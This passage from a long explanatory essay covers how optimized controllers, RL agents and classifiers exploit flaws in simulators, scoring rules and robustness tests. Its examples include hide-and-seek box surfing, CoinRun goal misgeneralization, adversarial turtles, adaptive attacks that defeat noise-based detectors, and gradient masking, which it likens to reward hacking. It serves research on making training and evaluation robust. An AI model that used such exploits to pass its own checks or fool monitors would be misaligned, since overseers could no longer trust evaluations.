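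Electronic circuits present the same problem. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Thompson scored each candidate on a real reconfigurable chip. By Jakobi's argument, a circuit evolved on one chip can depend on any peculiarity of that chip, since the peculiarity is present in every trial.

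For his gantry simulation, Jakobi modelled very little about light. Under the flashing lamps, a camera pixel aimed at the black wall nearly always returned a value from 0 to 13, and one aimed at either shape returned 14 or 15. A pixel aimed at the floor or ceiling could return anything. How the values varied within these ranges was an implementation aspect, so each trial used one of three rules:

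- Every pixel changed at random over time, on average every two seconds.
- Every pixel changed only when the robot turned, on average every 25 degrees.
- All pixels in the same range had one fixed value for the whole trial.

A controller evolved under only the first rule could have relied on the flicker, much as the light seeker relied on noise, and one evolved under only the third could have relied on the absence of flicker. The three rules have little in common except the ranges, which are real. Jakobi also varied the camera's alignment, the edges of the shapes and the robot's momentum, because the real gantry had a warped mirror and loose drive belts.

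Under the flashing lamps, a controller evolved in this simulation reached the triangle in 98 of 100 real trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One failure happened while someone was polishing the rails and Jakobi's body blocked the light. Another had no clear cause. In the other three, the robot missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time, though in two of them it had found the triangle on its second turn and was heading towards it.

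These are strong results for a crude simulation, but they don't isolate the effect of the variation. Jakobi also changed the type of neural network and the evolutionary algorithm, so the improvement over the earlier controllers has several possible causes. He reports no runs of either task with the variation switched off, so it is unclear which of the randomized features mattered or how a controller evolved without them would have done.

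### Finding everything that has to vary

The method works only if the designer has identified every implementation aspect. Jakobi calls this the hardest part, because most of these aspects are incidental by-products of the modelling. He could randomize the false wall at the T-junction because he had put it there himself. If he had overlooked it, every trial would have contained the same wall, and a controller that exploited it would have survived the whole evolutionary process.

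A simulation can model some behavior inaccurately if that behavior earns no reward. Jakobi used this approach in *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998) for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. An accurate model would have had to cover colliding legs, a dragging belly and legs that push against each other. Jakobi left these out because none of them happen when the robot walks well. His simulator calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the movements of its legs, giving each leg less weight the higher it was in the air. This is physically wrong, since a raised leg doesn't push the robot at all. But in the simulator's fastest gait, the legs moving the right way pressed firmly on the ground and the others stayed high, which is also how a real robot walks. Penalties for instability and for dragging the belly ruled out most of the other behavior that the simulator modeled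 inaccurately.

Jakobi found that this simulation needed no random variation. He reports that the controllers evolved in it worked on the real robot, but he gives no measurements because the legs had no position sensors. He acknowledges that the approach may be useless for many robots, since the designer must know in advance what successful movement looks like.

Another option is to add noise somewhere that requires no list. In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton evolved neural networks to make a simulated four-legged robot climb over a wall, and added random noise to the network's connection weights each time the program built a controller. Friction stayed constant during evolution but varied at random in a held-out test afterwards. Controllers evolved without weight noise did significantly worse in this test than they had with constant friction, while those evolved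 with weight noise showed no significant change.

The paper's extremely small p-values, below 10⁻²⁵ for the effect of friction, overstate the evidence. A rank test on 20 independent runs per group can't produce values that low, so the analysis must have counted repeated trials of the same controller as independent. Stanton also tested only in simulation, and says that the results don't establish base-set exclusivity. Weight noise may not be able to provide it, because it penalizes controllers that need precise weights, and an exploit of a false wall or of constant sensor noise might work with many different weights.

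Even a complete list wouldn't correct a bad scoring rule. Jakobi assumes that the controllers with reliably high scores are exactly the ones that do the task, so the argument doesn't cover cases like the circling boat. The designer also decides what counts as the task. The gantry robot had to tell one triangle from one square, and a designer who wanted it to recognize triangles in general would have to include other shapes.

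### Variation that stops evolution

Jakobi's second limit is on the amount of variation. A simulation can be very inaccurate and still produce controllers that work in reality, if the variation covers its errors. A less accurate simulation needs more variation, and with too much variation no reliable controllers evolve. This happened in the gantry experiment. Jakobi first used the same kind of network and algorithm as the earlier researchers, and repeated runs produced no reliable controller. He concluded that those networks could not cope with so much uncertainty, and replaced them.

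In such a case the filter rejects legitimate solutions along with the exploits, but the designer can see the failure because nothing scores well. If the designer instead leaves a false feature of the simulation constant, controllers score well and the problem stays hidden until someone tests the real robot.

Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, measured how close evolution can come to this limit. They evolved controllers for five simulated walking and jumping robots, varied the robots' starting postures, and scored every population twice under independent draws. They then calculated how far each candidate moved in the ranking, as a fraction of the population. If the rankings were pure chance, the average move would be about one third, because that is the expected distance between two random points on a line of length one. With an average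 move of $d$, they define the remaining signal as

$$\frac{0.333 - d}{0.333}$$

The signal is 100% if the two rankings agree completely and 0% if they are unrelated. When the starting joint angles varied by about 0.1 radians (6 degrees), the signal was 25% for a one-legged hopper and only 3% for a humanoid. In the humanoid's population of 500, candidates moved about 161 places on average between the two rankings, compared with 166 expected by chance. The hopper learned its task despite this noise, but the humanoid did not learn to walk. When the variation was 0.03 radians, the humanoid learned to walk in most runs.

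Running more trials per evaluation is an obvious way to strengthen a weak signal. Carvalho and Nolfi tried up to ten trials and lengthened the runs to match. The hopper, the humanoid and a four-legged robot improved, another robot showed no significant change, and a two-legged walker got worse. They suggest that the walker got worse because averaging over many trials favours mediocre strategies that never fail badly.

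They also repeated the experiment with a different scoring rule that rewarded moving forward and also gave most of the robots one point per time step for staying upright. In most runs, the robots quickly found a stable posture and stood still, which earned about 1,000 points over a 1,000-step trial. Varying the starting posture did not remove this exploit of the scoring rule. Two of the robots learned to walk in some runs when the range of variation was 0.03 radians, but in none when it was widened to 0.1.

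Noise in the motor commands had a different effect. Carvalho and Nolfi tested it on three of the robots and found that standing still became less common when the noise was large. The robots evolved with large noise also scored better when tested with very little noise. The bonus remained, so standing still was rewarded as much as before. Carvalho and Nolfi attribute the improvement to the search, because noisy scores occasionally let a weaker candidate survive, which gives the population more chances to leave a mediocre strategy for a better one.

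## How much variation is needed to remove an exploit

Two decades after Jakobi's robot experiments, researchers were using domain randomization to train large neural networks, rewarding them for their performance across many versions of a simulated world.

### A robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand until the block matched a target orientation. After each success the hand got a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 successes. The network trained entirely in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, which got some of the mechanics wrong. For instance, tendons move the real fingers, but the simulation applied forces directly to the joints.

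At the start of each episode (one attempt at the task), the program randomly chose new physical properties and kept them until the episode ended. Friction varied by up to 30% in either direction, masses by up to 50%, and the damping of the joints by a factor of about three. The program also added noise to the sensor readings. To imitate real effects that the simulator left out, it delayed the motor commands, briefly froze the markers that tracked the hand and block, and gave the block small random pushes.

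To find out which of these changes mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five networks with different parts of the randomization left out. They ran each network ten times on the same real hand, alternating between networks in case the hand's condition changed.

| Left out of training | Median successes in a row | Mean | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
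| Physical properties | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Imitated real effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| Everything | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

The network trained without any randomization learned the task in simulation after about 3 years of simulated experience, while a network in the fully randomized simulation needed about 100 years to perform equally well. On the real hand, the network trained without randomization failed at the first target in six of its ten trials. Jakobi's reports lack this comparison. But each condition had only one network, so some of the difference could be luck in training, and the experiment doesn't identify which false features of the simulator the failing networks depended on.

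Sensor noise made little clear difference here because the tracking system was very accurate. In another version that located the block with cameras, leaving out sensor noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

Randomization narrowed the gap between simulation and reality but did not close it. The fully randomized network had a median of 50 successes in simulation and 13 on the real hand. When the researchers briefly tried a sphere, they got only a few rotations in a row. One explanation they suggest is that they had not randomized any of the simulator's settings for rolling.

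The successful network also had a memory, which let it adapt during an episode. Networks without memory reached a median of only 3 to 3.5 successes on the real hand. After five seconds of simulated handling, the memory's contents correctly predicted in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. A network with memory can detect its conditions and respond to them, which complicates Jakobi's argument that a controller has to ignore whatever varies between trials. This ability is useful for turning blocks, but an exploit could in principle adapt in the same way.

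Domain randomization is still in use. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper on robot hands, describes a variant that multiplies joint stiffness and damping by random factors between 0.3 and 3. It draws these factors once for each parallel simulation and keeps them fixed throughout training, so the variation comes from differences between the simulations.

### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

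In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each time step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

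Each game had one to three agents on each team and three to nine movable boxes, with random starting positions, rooms and walls. But every game used the MuJoCo physics engine, and agents always moved by applying a force to their own bodies, whether or not they were standing on the ground.

The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to drag a box to one of the locked ramps, climb on top of the box and hold on to it. A seeker could still push itself along while off the ground, so the box moved with it, and the seeker rode the box to the shelter and jumped in.

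Baker and colleagues call this "box surfing" and count it among the inaccuracies of the environment that the agents exploited. The exploit was invariant because surfing requires a free box and a ramp but doesn't depend on where the walls are or how many agents are playing. Varying the layout therefore did little to select against it.

Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists other exploits from the same project. Hiders used the simulator's contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards. In rare cases, hiders ran away endlessly with a box when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. The remedy was to change the scoring rule, so that in the main version of the game an agent lost ten points for going too far outside.

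Baker and colleagues observed six stages of strategy, of which surfing was the fifth, and they also tested how many stages appeared with less randomization. All three versions with random walls went through all six stages, including one with a fixed team size and a fixed number and shape of boxes. None of the four versions without walls got beyond the fourth stage, and the least varied one stopped at the second. Surfing therefore appeared only in the more varied versions. Baker and colleagues think variation helps agents discover how to use tools, and it may also have helped them discover this exploit. The comparison isn't a clean test, because removing the walls also changes the game.

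They report no version in which the movement rule varied. If agents in half the games could push themselves only while touching the ground, surfing would fail in those games. But the agents had memory, so they might have learned to check which rule applied before fetching a box.

The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building a shelter. This removed the benefit of surfing without correcting the physics, but it didn't always work, because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time.

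### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In hide-and-seek, the experimenters held the exploitable feature constant. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) varied such a feature in a controlled share of the training levels. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points for reaching a coin.

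In their basic training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When they placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Running right was an exploit, but the scoring rule was correct, unlike the circling boat's, so moving the coin was enough to expose the problem.

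The training levels already varied in other ways, because a program generated their obstacles and enemies at random. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, used 100,000 different levels and still produced an agent that ran past the coin. That variation taught the agent to get through unfamiliar levels, but running right led to the coin in every training level.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a different share of the levels for each. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further.

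The pressure from those 2% is surprisingly small. In *CoinRun*, the agent that was not looking for the coin still got it in 59% of the random levels, simply because the coin was often in its way, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. An agent that runs right therefore misses the coin about 41% of the time. If its results in the other levels don't change, ignoring the coin costs it

$$0.02 \times 0.41 \times 10 \approx 0.08$$

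points per level on average, less than 1% of the maximum. Such a small loss is probably enough because looking for the coin costs almost nothing in the other 98% of levels. An exploit that earned more than the honest solution in ordinary levels would need a larger dose. With an advantage of 1 point there, for example, it would still win at 2% even if it earned nothing at all in the random levels.

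*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the range of coin positions rather than the share of levels. An agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere.

A narrow range of variation worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. As they enlarged the region, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. This may be because a mouse that heads for the corner ends up close to cheese placed anywhere in a small region there, so it loses little by ignoring the cheese at first.

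In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. The researchers then gave the trained agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Randomizing the position didn't teach the agent whether colour or shape mattered, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line. A designer who wanted the agent to seek lines should have varied the colour too.

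### Searching for the levels that expose an exploit

Langosco and colleagues knew which feature to randomize because they had created the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that doesn't require this knowledge. The method searches for levels where the agent does much worse than it could and trains on those more often.

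The measure it uses is regret:

$$\text{regret} = \text{best achievable return} - \text{the agent's return}$$

The return is the total reward in a level, with later rewards counting for less. In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to make even that regret small. Selecting the levels with the worst scores can instead concentrate on levels where nobody could score well, such as unsolvable ones, which give a low score but no regret.

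Abdel Sadek and colleagues first prove that ordinary randomization can fail. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one. An agent that pursues the wrong goal can be perfect in all the other levels, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. No training process finds the exact optimum. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it may produce an agent with the wrong goal. For example, if one level in 1,000 has its cheese in an unusual place, ignoring the cheese lowers the average return by at most 0.001. Training to within 0.01 of the optimum might never correct that behavior.

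Under minimax regret, the adversary can pick levels with unusual cheese every time, however rare they are otherwise, and the same agent's regret may then be close to 1. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. This guarantee assumes an adversary that always finds the worst levels, though the paper also gives a weaker guarantee for imperfect adversaries.

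The experiments used three maze tasks, each with a wrong goal that works in most of the training levels.

| Task | Usual levels | Rare levels | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | Reach the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys, even surplus ones |

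The rare levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of training. With ordinary domain randomization, agents generally pursued the wrong goal until the share of rare levels reached about 10% in two of the tasks and about 1% in the dish task. Langosco and colleagues found 2% sufficient in CoinRun, so there is no general threshold. Training for much longer made the agents in the dish task only slightly more robust.

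Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with two existing methods that approximate the adversary. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the ordinary training mixture, keeps a list of those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on that list. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels on its list and keeps the edited versions that give high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a usual level into a rare one. In the corner task, every version of both methods avoided the wrong goal when 1% of the levels were rare.

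Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable return. In practice, the researchers used the highest return the agent had ever obtained in a level. For comparison, they wrote a program that calculated the true optimum for each maze. With these exact values, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in all three tasks at every share of rare levels above zero, including one in 100,000.

ACCEL did worse than ordinary randomization in the keys-and-chests task when it used the practical estimate of regret. The rare levels contain only three chests, so the agent seldom got a high return by chance. Its highest recorded return was well below the maximum possible, which made the estimated regret too low. As a result, ACCEL failed to select the levels that would have corrected the agent. The exact solver could be used only because the mazes were simple enough to solve by computer, so its results show what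 the approach could achieve with better estimates.

The methods also became less reliable as the rare levels became rarer, and they had nothing to amplify when the training mixture contained none. ACCEL could still succeed in that case if its edits could create rare levels. Part of the designer's problem then becomes choosing what the edits can change instead of what to randomize. In the yellow-line maze, an adversary that could only move walls would never produce a red line.

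Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, though they acknowledge that it often may not be. If the scoring rule rewards an exploit in every level, an agent that uses the exploit as well as possible has no regret in any level. The adversary would have no basis for training the circling boat on different courses, because the boat was doing well by the game's score.

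### The number of environments needed to exclude a misleading feature

A related theory from image and text classification gives the exact number of training environments needed in a simplified case. It concerns invariant risk minimization, which trains classifiers on data from several environments, such as photographs from several places. The method looks for features on which the same simple classifier is best in every environment. A misleading feature, such as the grass behind a cow, is meant to fail this check because its relation to the label changes from place to place.

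*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows when this succeeds. In its model, each example has some genuine features, whose relation to the label never changes, and $d$ misleading features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. The features have normally distributed noise, and the classifier's input is a linear mixture of them. Training data is unlimited, and each example is marked with the environment it comes from. If there are more than $d$ training environments and they differ enough, the method uses only the genuine features. With $d$ environments or fewer, the best solution by the method's own criterion relies on misleading features.

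An invented example with two misleading features shows why. A classifier has to tell photographs of cows from those of camels, and the two features are how green and how bright the picture is. The table gives the averages for cows, and the averages for camels are the negatives of these. Each feature has independent noise with variance 1, so their sum has variance 2. In this model, the best weight for a feature is twice its average divided by its variance.

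| Place | Greenness | Brightness | Sum | Best weight for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With training data from A and B only, greenness alone fails the check because its best weight is 6 in A and 2 in B. Brightness fails for the same reason. But the sum of the two passes because it has the same best weight in both places. A classifier that uses the sum as well as the genuine features has more information than one that uses only the genuine features, and it makes fewer errors in training, so the optimizer selects it. In a new place where cows have values of −3 and −1, the sum wrongly indicates camels.

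Adding place C rules out the sum of the two features, and no other weighted combination of them has the same best weight in all three places. Removing two misleading features therefore requires three environments, and removing a hundred would require 101.

This count doesn't transfer directly to domain randomization, which normally maximizes average reward and doesn't check for invariance. The number of environments is also rarely the obstacle, because a randomized simulator can produce thousands with almost no effort. Making them differ enough is harder. If cows had a greenness of 3 in every training place, greenness would pass the invariance check however many places there were. The movement rule in hide-and-seek was also constant across environments, as were what Jakobi called implementation aspects whenever a designer forgot to vary them.

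Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that the count stops being a guarantee when the classifier sees a non-linear mixture of the features, as it would in real photographs. They construct a classifier that agrees with the honest one on nearly all the training data and relies on the misleading features everywhere else. In a simplified version of the theorem, the share of training examples on which the two may differ is at most

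$$e^{-d\,(\epsilon-1)^2/8}$$

for values of $\epsilon$ between 1 and 2, where a larger $\epsilon$ means that a new environment has to be further from the training ones before the guarantee of failure applies. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, this is fewer than 3 examples in 100 trillion, so no realistic test on training data would tell the two classifiers apart. If the misleading features are strong enough and their relation to the label reverses in the new environment, the constructed classifier can be wrong on more than 97% of examples.

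The proof shows that such a classifier exists and scores almost perfectly on the method's criterion, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training would find it. Some CoinRun agents learned to look for coins anywhere, which suggests that training sometimes generalizes well beyond the conditions it covered. A guarantee would require training environments that approximately cover all possible ones, and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ordinary training could then be expected to do just as well.

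## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed their classifier mathematically, while researchers who study adversarial examples actually search for exploits. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a neural network mislabels it.

An image-classification network computes a score for each label. Anyone with access to its weights can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect a chosen score. Many small changes that raise the "rifle" score can together give a picture of a turtle a high score as a rifle. The altered picture is an exploit, and a brittleness test would check whether the wrong label survives a change of angle, distance or lighting.

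### Stop signs at different distances

Early tests suggested that adversarial alterations usually would not survive a change in viewing distance. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed stop signs from a car, altered the pictures with three standard methods and printed them. They then photographed the printouts from 0.5 and 1.5 metres and ran an object-detection program on the new photographs. At 0.5 metres, the program found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with one of the methods. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the alteration had almost no effect.

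A baseline of 28% leaves limited room for an alteration to lower it. Moving farther away also doesn't always weaken an alteration's effect. When one method was used to alter signs to fool a different network, the same program found them 70% as often as unaltered signs at 0.5 metres, but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that each alteration works best at a particular distance, so a car approaching a sign would still label it correctly in most video frames. They asked whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions, and suggested that if not, adversarial examples might prove to be "a curiosity with little practical impact."

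Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried to use this fragility as a defence. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, they altered every image before classifying it, for example by compressing it or reducing its colour depth. Some of the transformations were partly random, which they expected to make the defence hard to circumvent. Their best version stopped 60% of strong attacks by attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence, and 90% of attacks by those with less access.

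### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the changes in viewpoint part of the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $y^*$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. $T$ is a range of transformations, such as rotations and changes of lighting, and $t$ is one of them, drawn at random. The first term rewards a high probability of $y^*$ after the transformation. The second penalizes visible differences from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

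The program cannot average over every possible rotation, so at each step it draws a new random sample of rotations, averages the gradients over them and changes the image slightly. This method is much like domain randomization, except that the optimizer adjusts an image instead of a controller, and the goal is to produce an exploit.

Averaging the logarithm of the probability favours exploits that rarely fail. Suppose one altered image gets the wrong label with 99% probability from nine viewpoints in ten and 0.1% from the tenth, while another gets it with 60% probability from every viewpoint. The method prefers the second image because its average logarithm is higher (−0.51 against −0.70), even though its average probability is lower (60% against 89%). In Qbert, by contrast, plain averaging preserved an unreliable exploit.

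Athalye and colleagues chose the target labels at random. They tested the finished examples under new random transformations, except for two 3D-printed objects, which they tested from many angles.

| Type of example | Number | What varied | Share of views with the chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat image | 1,000 | Size, rotation up to 22.5°, brightness, noise, position | 96.4% |
| Rendered 3D object | 200 | Any rotation, camera distance, position, background | 83.4% |
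| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 1 | Angle, lighting and other real conditions | 82% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 1 | Angle, lighting and other real conditions | 59% |

The classifier labelled the turtle correctly in only 2 of 100 photographs. In the other 16 photographs where the attack failed, it chose a third label, often one close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster". These results answer Lu and colleagues' question, though the researchers tested only two physical objects, which they photographed while walking around them. The attack's success rate also varied among the 200 rendered objects, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

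Printing the objects also introduced a reality gap, because the 3D printer reproduced colours inaccurately and the errors differed between prints. Athalye and colleagues therefore added random colour errors, camera noise and lighting changes to the simulated transformations. This is essentially Jakobi's remedy of varying whatever the simulation gets wrong, and it worked just as well for producing an exploit.

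The adversarial examples were robust mainly to the kinds of transformation that the search had varied, and the method gives no guarantee outside that distribution, $T$. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues also tested "universal" perturbations, which fool a classifier when added to almost any image. These worked on many different pictures but did not reliably survive rotations and similar changes.

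If a defence transforms the input at random, an attacker can include those transformations in $T$ and search for an image that still fools the classifier after being transformed. Athalye and colleagues conclude that such defences are not secure, and they list Guo and colleagues' method among those that later attacks defeated.

### The price of surviving more conditions

Athalye and colleagues report that an exploit generally needs a larger change to the image to work from every angle than to work from a single angle. An exploit needs a smaller change to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees than to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together, and 3D objects generally need larger changes than flat images.

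The researchers report no experiment in which only the range of transformations grows. Their averages suggest that a wider range requires a larger visible change, since the visible difference was about 100 times larger on their scale for rendered objects than for flat images. But the comparison mixes several causes. The researchers used the same penalty for visible differences on every flat image but tuned it for each rendered object, and the objects also had to survive changes that a flat image never undergoes.

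Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had worked on the earlier stop-sign study, found in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) that a tiny change was enough to hide a stop sign from a standard detection program in a single image. They then searched for one pattern that would work throughout a set of videos filmed while approaching stop signs, and tested it on videos that the search had not used. They found patterns that worked, but all of them changed the sign conspicuously. Adding a penalty for differing from a normal sign altered the pattern's appearance but did not make the change small.

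Fooling the program with printed signs was harder still. All three selected patterns fooled it reliably when pasted digitally into videos. On printed signs, two of them worked only occasionally, and the third, which worked better, was much more extreme.

Invariance therefore required larger changes in these experiments, and a limit on the size of the change can prevent invariant exploits. At the extreme, no adversarial image can keep its effect under a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. But the larger changes often left objects recognizable. People could still tell that the altered turtle was a turtle, even where the changes were noticeable.

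### Detectors that test for sensitivity to noise

Other defences explicitly test for brittleness. Ordinary photographs usually keep their label when someone adds a little random noise, but many adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary between two labels that noise pushes them back across it. A detector can therefore add noise to each image and reject those for which the classifier's scores change too much.

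*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu et al., 2019) began by testing a detector that relied only on how stable an image's classification was under noise. The detector separated natural from adversarial images perfectly when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker also optimized for stability under noise, the adversarial images became as stable as natural ones within about 100 search steps, and then more stable.

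Yu and colleagues added a second check, which counted the steps an attack needed to change an image's label and rejected images that needed too many. Natural images keep their labels under random noise, but a deliberately chosen change can still alter those labels easily. An adversarial image that has moved far from the decision boundary to survive noise is harder to relabel in this way. Yu and colleagues therefore expected an attacker who satisfied one check to fail the other.

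The table gives detection rates for attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when each detector also rejects 20% of natural images. The attacker knows the detector, and the rows differ in the step size of the attacker's search.

| Step size of the search | Noise check alone | Closeness check alone | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
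| Large | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack's images became more robust to noise, they failed the closeness check more often. With large steps, the noise check caught 6.6% of adversarial images but rejected 20% of natural ones, so failing the noise check was evidence that an image was natural.

Even with the combined detector, a pass became much weaker evidence that an image was natural once attackers optimized against the detector. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught 91.5% of one type of attack when the attacker didn't know about it, so a pass multiplied the odds that an image was natural by 0.90/0.085, or about 11. When attackers optimized the same type of attack against the detector, the lowest detection rate was 26.4%, and a pass multiplied the odds by 0.90/0.736, or about 1.2.

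Yu and colleagues did not claim that their detector was unbeatable. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found images that all passed both of its checks, and the classifier labelled fewer than 1% of them correctly. The conflict between the two checks had hampered a search that combined four goals in a single objective, but a simpler search avoided it. The detector's closeness check used a non-standard version of a common attack, and Tramèr and colleagues think the standard version would probably have worked better.

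Tramèr and colleagues also examined a noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues, which had a reported detection rate of 71.4%. One version used a single source of noise and another used ten, which meant running the classifier on thousands of noisy copies of each image. A preliminary attack lowered the detection rate to 17% with one source and 10% with ten, and an improved attack lowered both to zero. The detector did slightly worse with more sources because each one adds a chance of rejecting a natural image by mistake, so every check had to be more lenient to keep the overall false alarm rate fixed.

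This detector's designers had tested it against examples optimized to survive noise. Those examples survived, but they had unusually confident scores, which the detector could detect. The successful attack produced images that resembled ordinary ones in both their response to noise and their confidence scores. Testing only against the obvious kind of invariant exploit would have overstated the detector's effectiveness.

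Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen recently published defences, nearly all of which had already passed tests that their designers intended to be adaptive. They conclude, in what they call an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem", that for any attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust.

The attackers in these experiments knew everything about the detector and could usually follow gradients towards a pass, whereas an evolutionary algorithm or a reinforcement-learning agent often gets only a score. These conditions favour the argument more than most. The results show that invariant exploits existed close to natural images and that a well-informed search could reach them. The classifiers also had not been trained against adversarial examples. Such training makes it much harder to match an image to another class's internal scores, and Tramèr and colleagues leave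 open how well a noise-based detector would work with a classifier trained this way.

### Training a network against the worst change

Adversarial training exposes a network to adversarial examples while it learns. The optimizer now adjusts the network's weights, so an exploit is a network that passes the robustness test used in training without being robust. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, follow a formulation by Aleksander Madry and colleagues:

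$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big) \right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximization searches for the most damaging version $x'$ of each image that changes no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. For small colour images, $\epsilon$ is commonly 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that even the most damaging version gets the right label.

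If training could solve the inner problem exactly, a low objective value would mean that the network was robust to such changes, at least on the training images. This is impractical for large networks, so training relies on an approximation. The single-step method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full amount in the direction that seems to increase the loss. Multi-step methods take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), multi-step training often takes about ten times as much computation.

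### How a network passes the single-step test

The single-step method assumes that the loss will keep rising in the direction it first rises, but training can make this false. Suppose a picture consists of a single brightness value, and the network mislabels it if the value rises by 8 but labels it correctly if the value falls by 8. The loss starts to rise as brightness increases, so the method raises the brightness by 8 and finds the error.

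Training can correct the error, or it can add a small ripple to the loss around the original value, so that the slope there points toward darker values. The test then lowers the brightness by 8 and detects no error, so the model passes even though the error at the brighter value is as bad as before.

Tramèr and colleagues found that something similar had happened to a large ImageNet classifier that another group had trained with single-step examples. They note the resemblance to reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Against a single-step attack, the network was wrong on 26.6% of images, not much more than its 22.0% on unaltered images. When they moved each image a small distance at random before computing the gradient, while keeping the same limit on the total change, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

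The random move took the image away from the ripple. It did slightly better than computing the gradient twice, which gave an error rate of 58.3%. Near the original image, the gradient was a worse guide to adversarial examples than a random direction.

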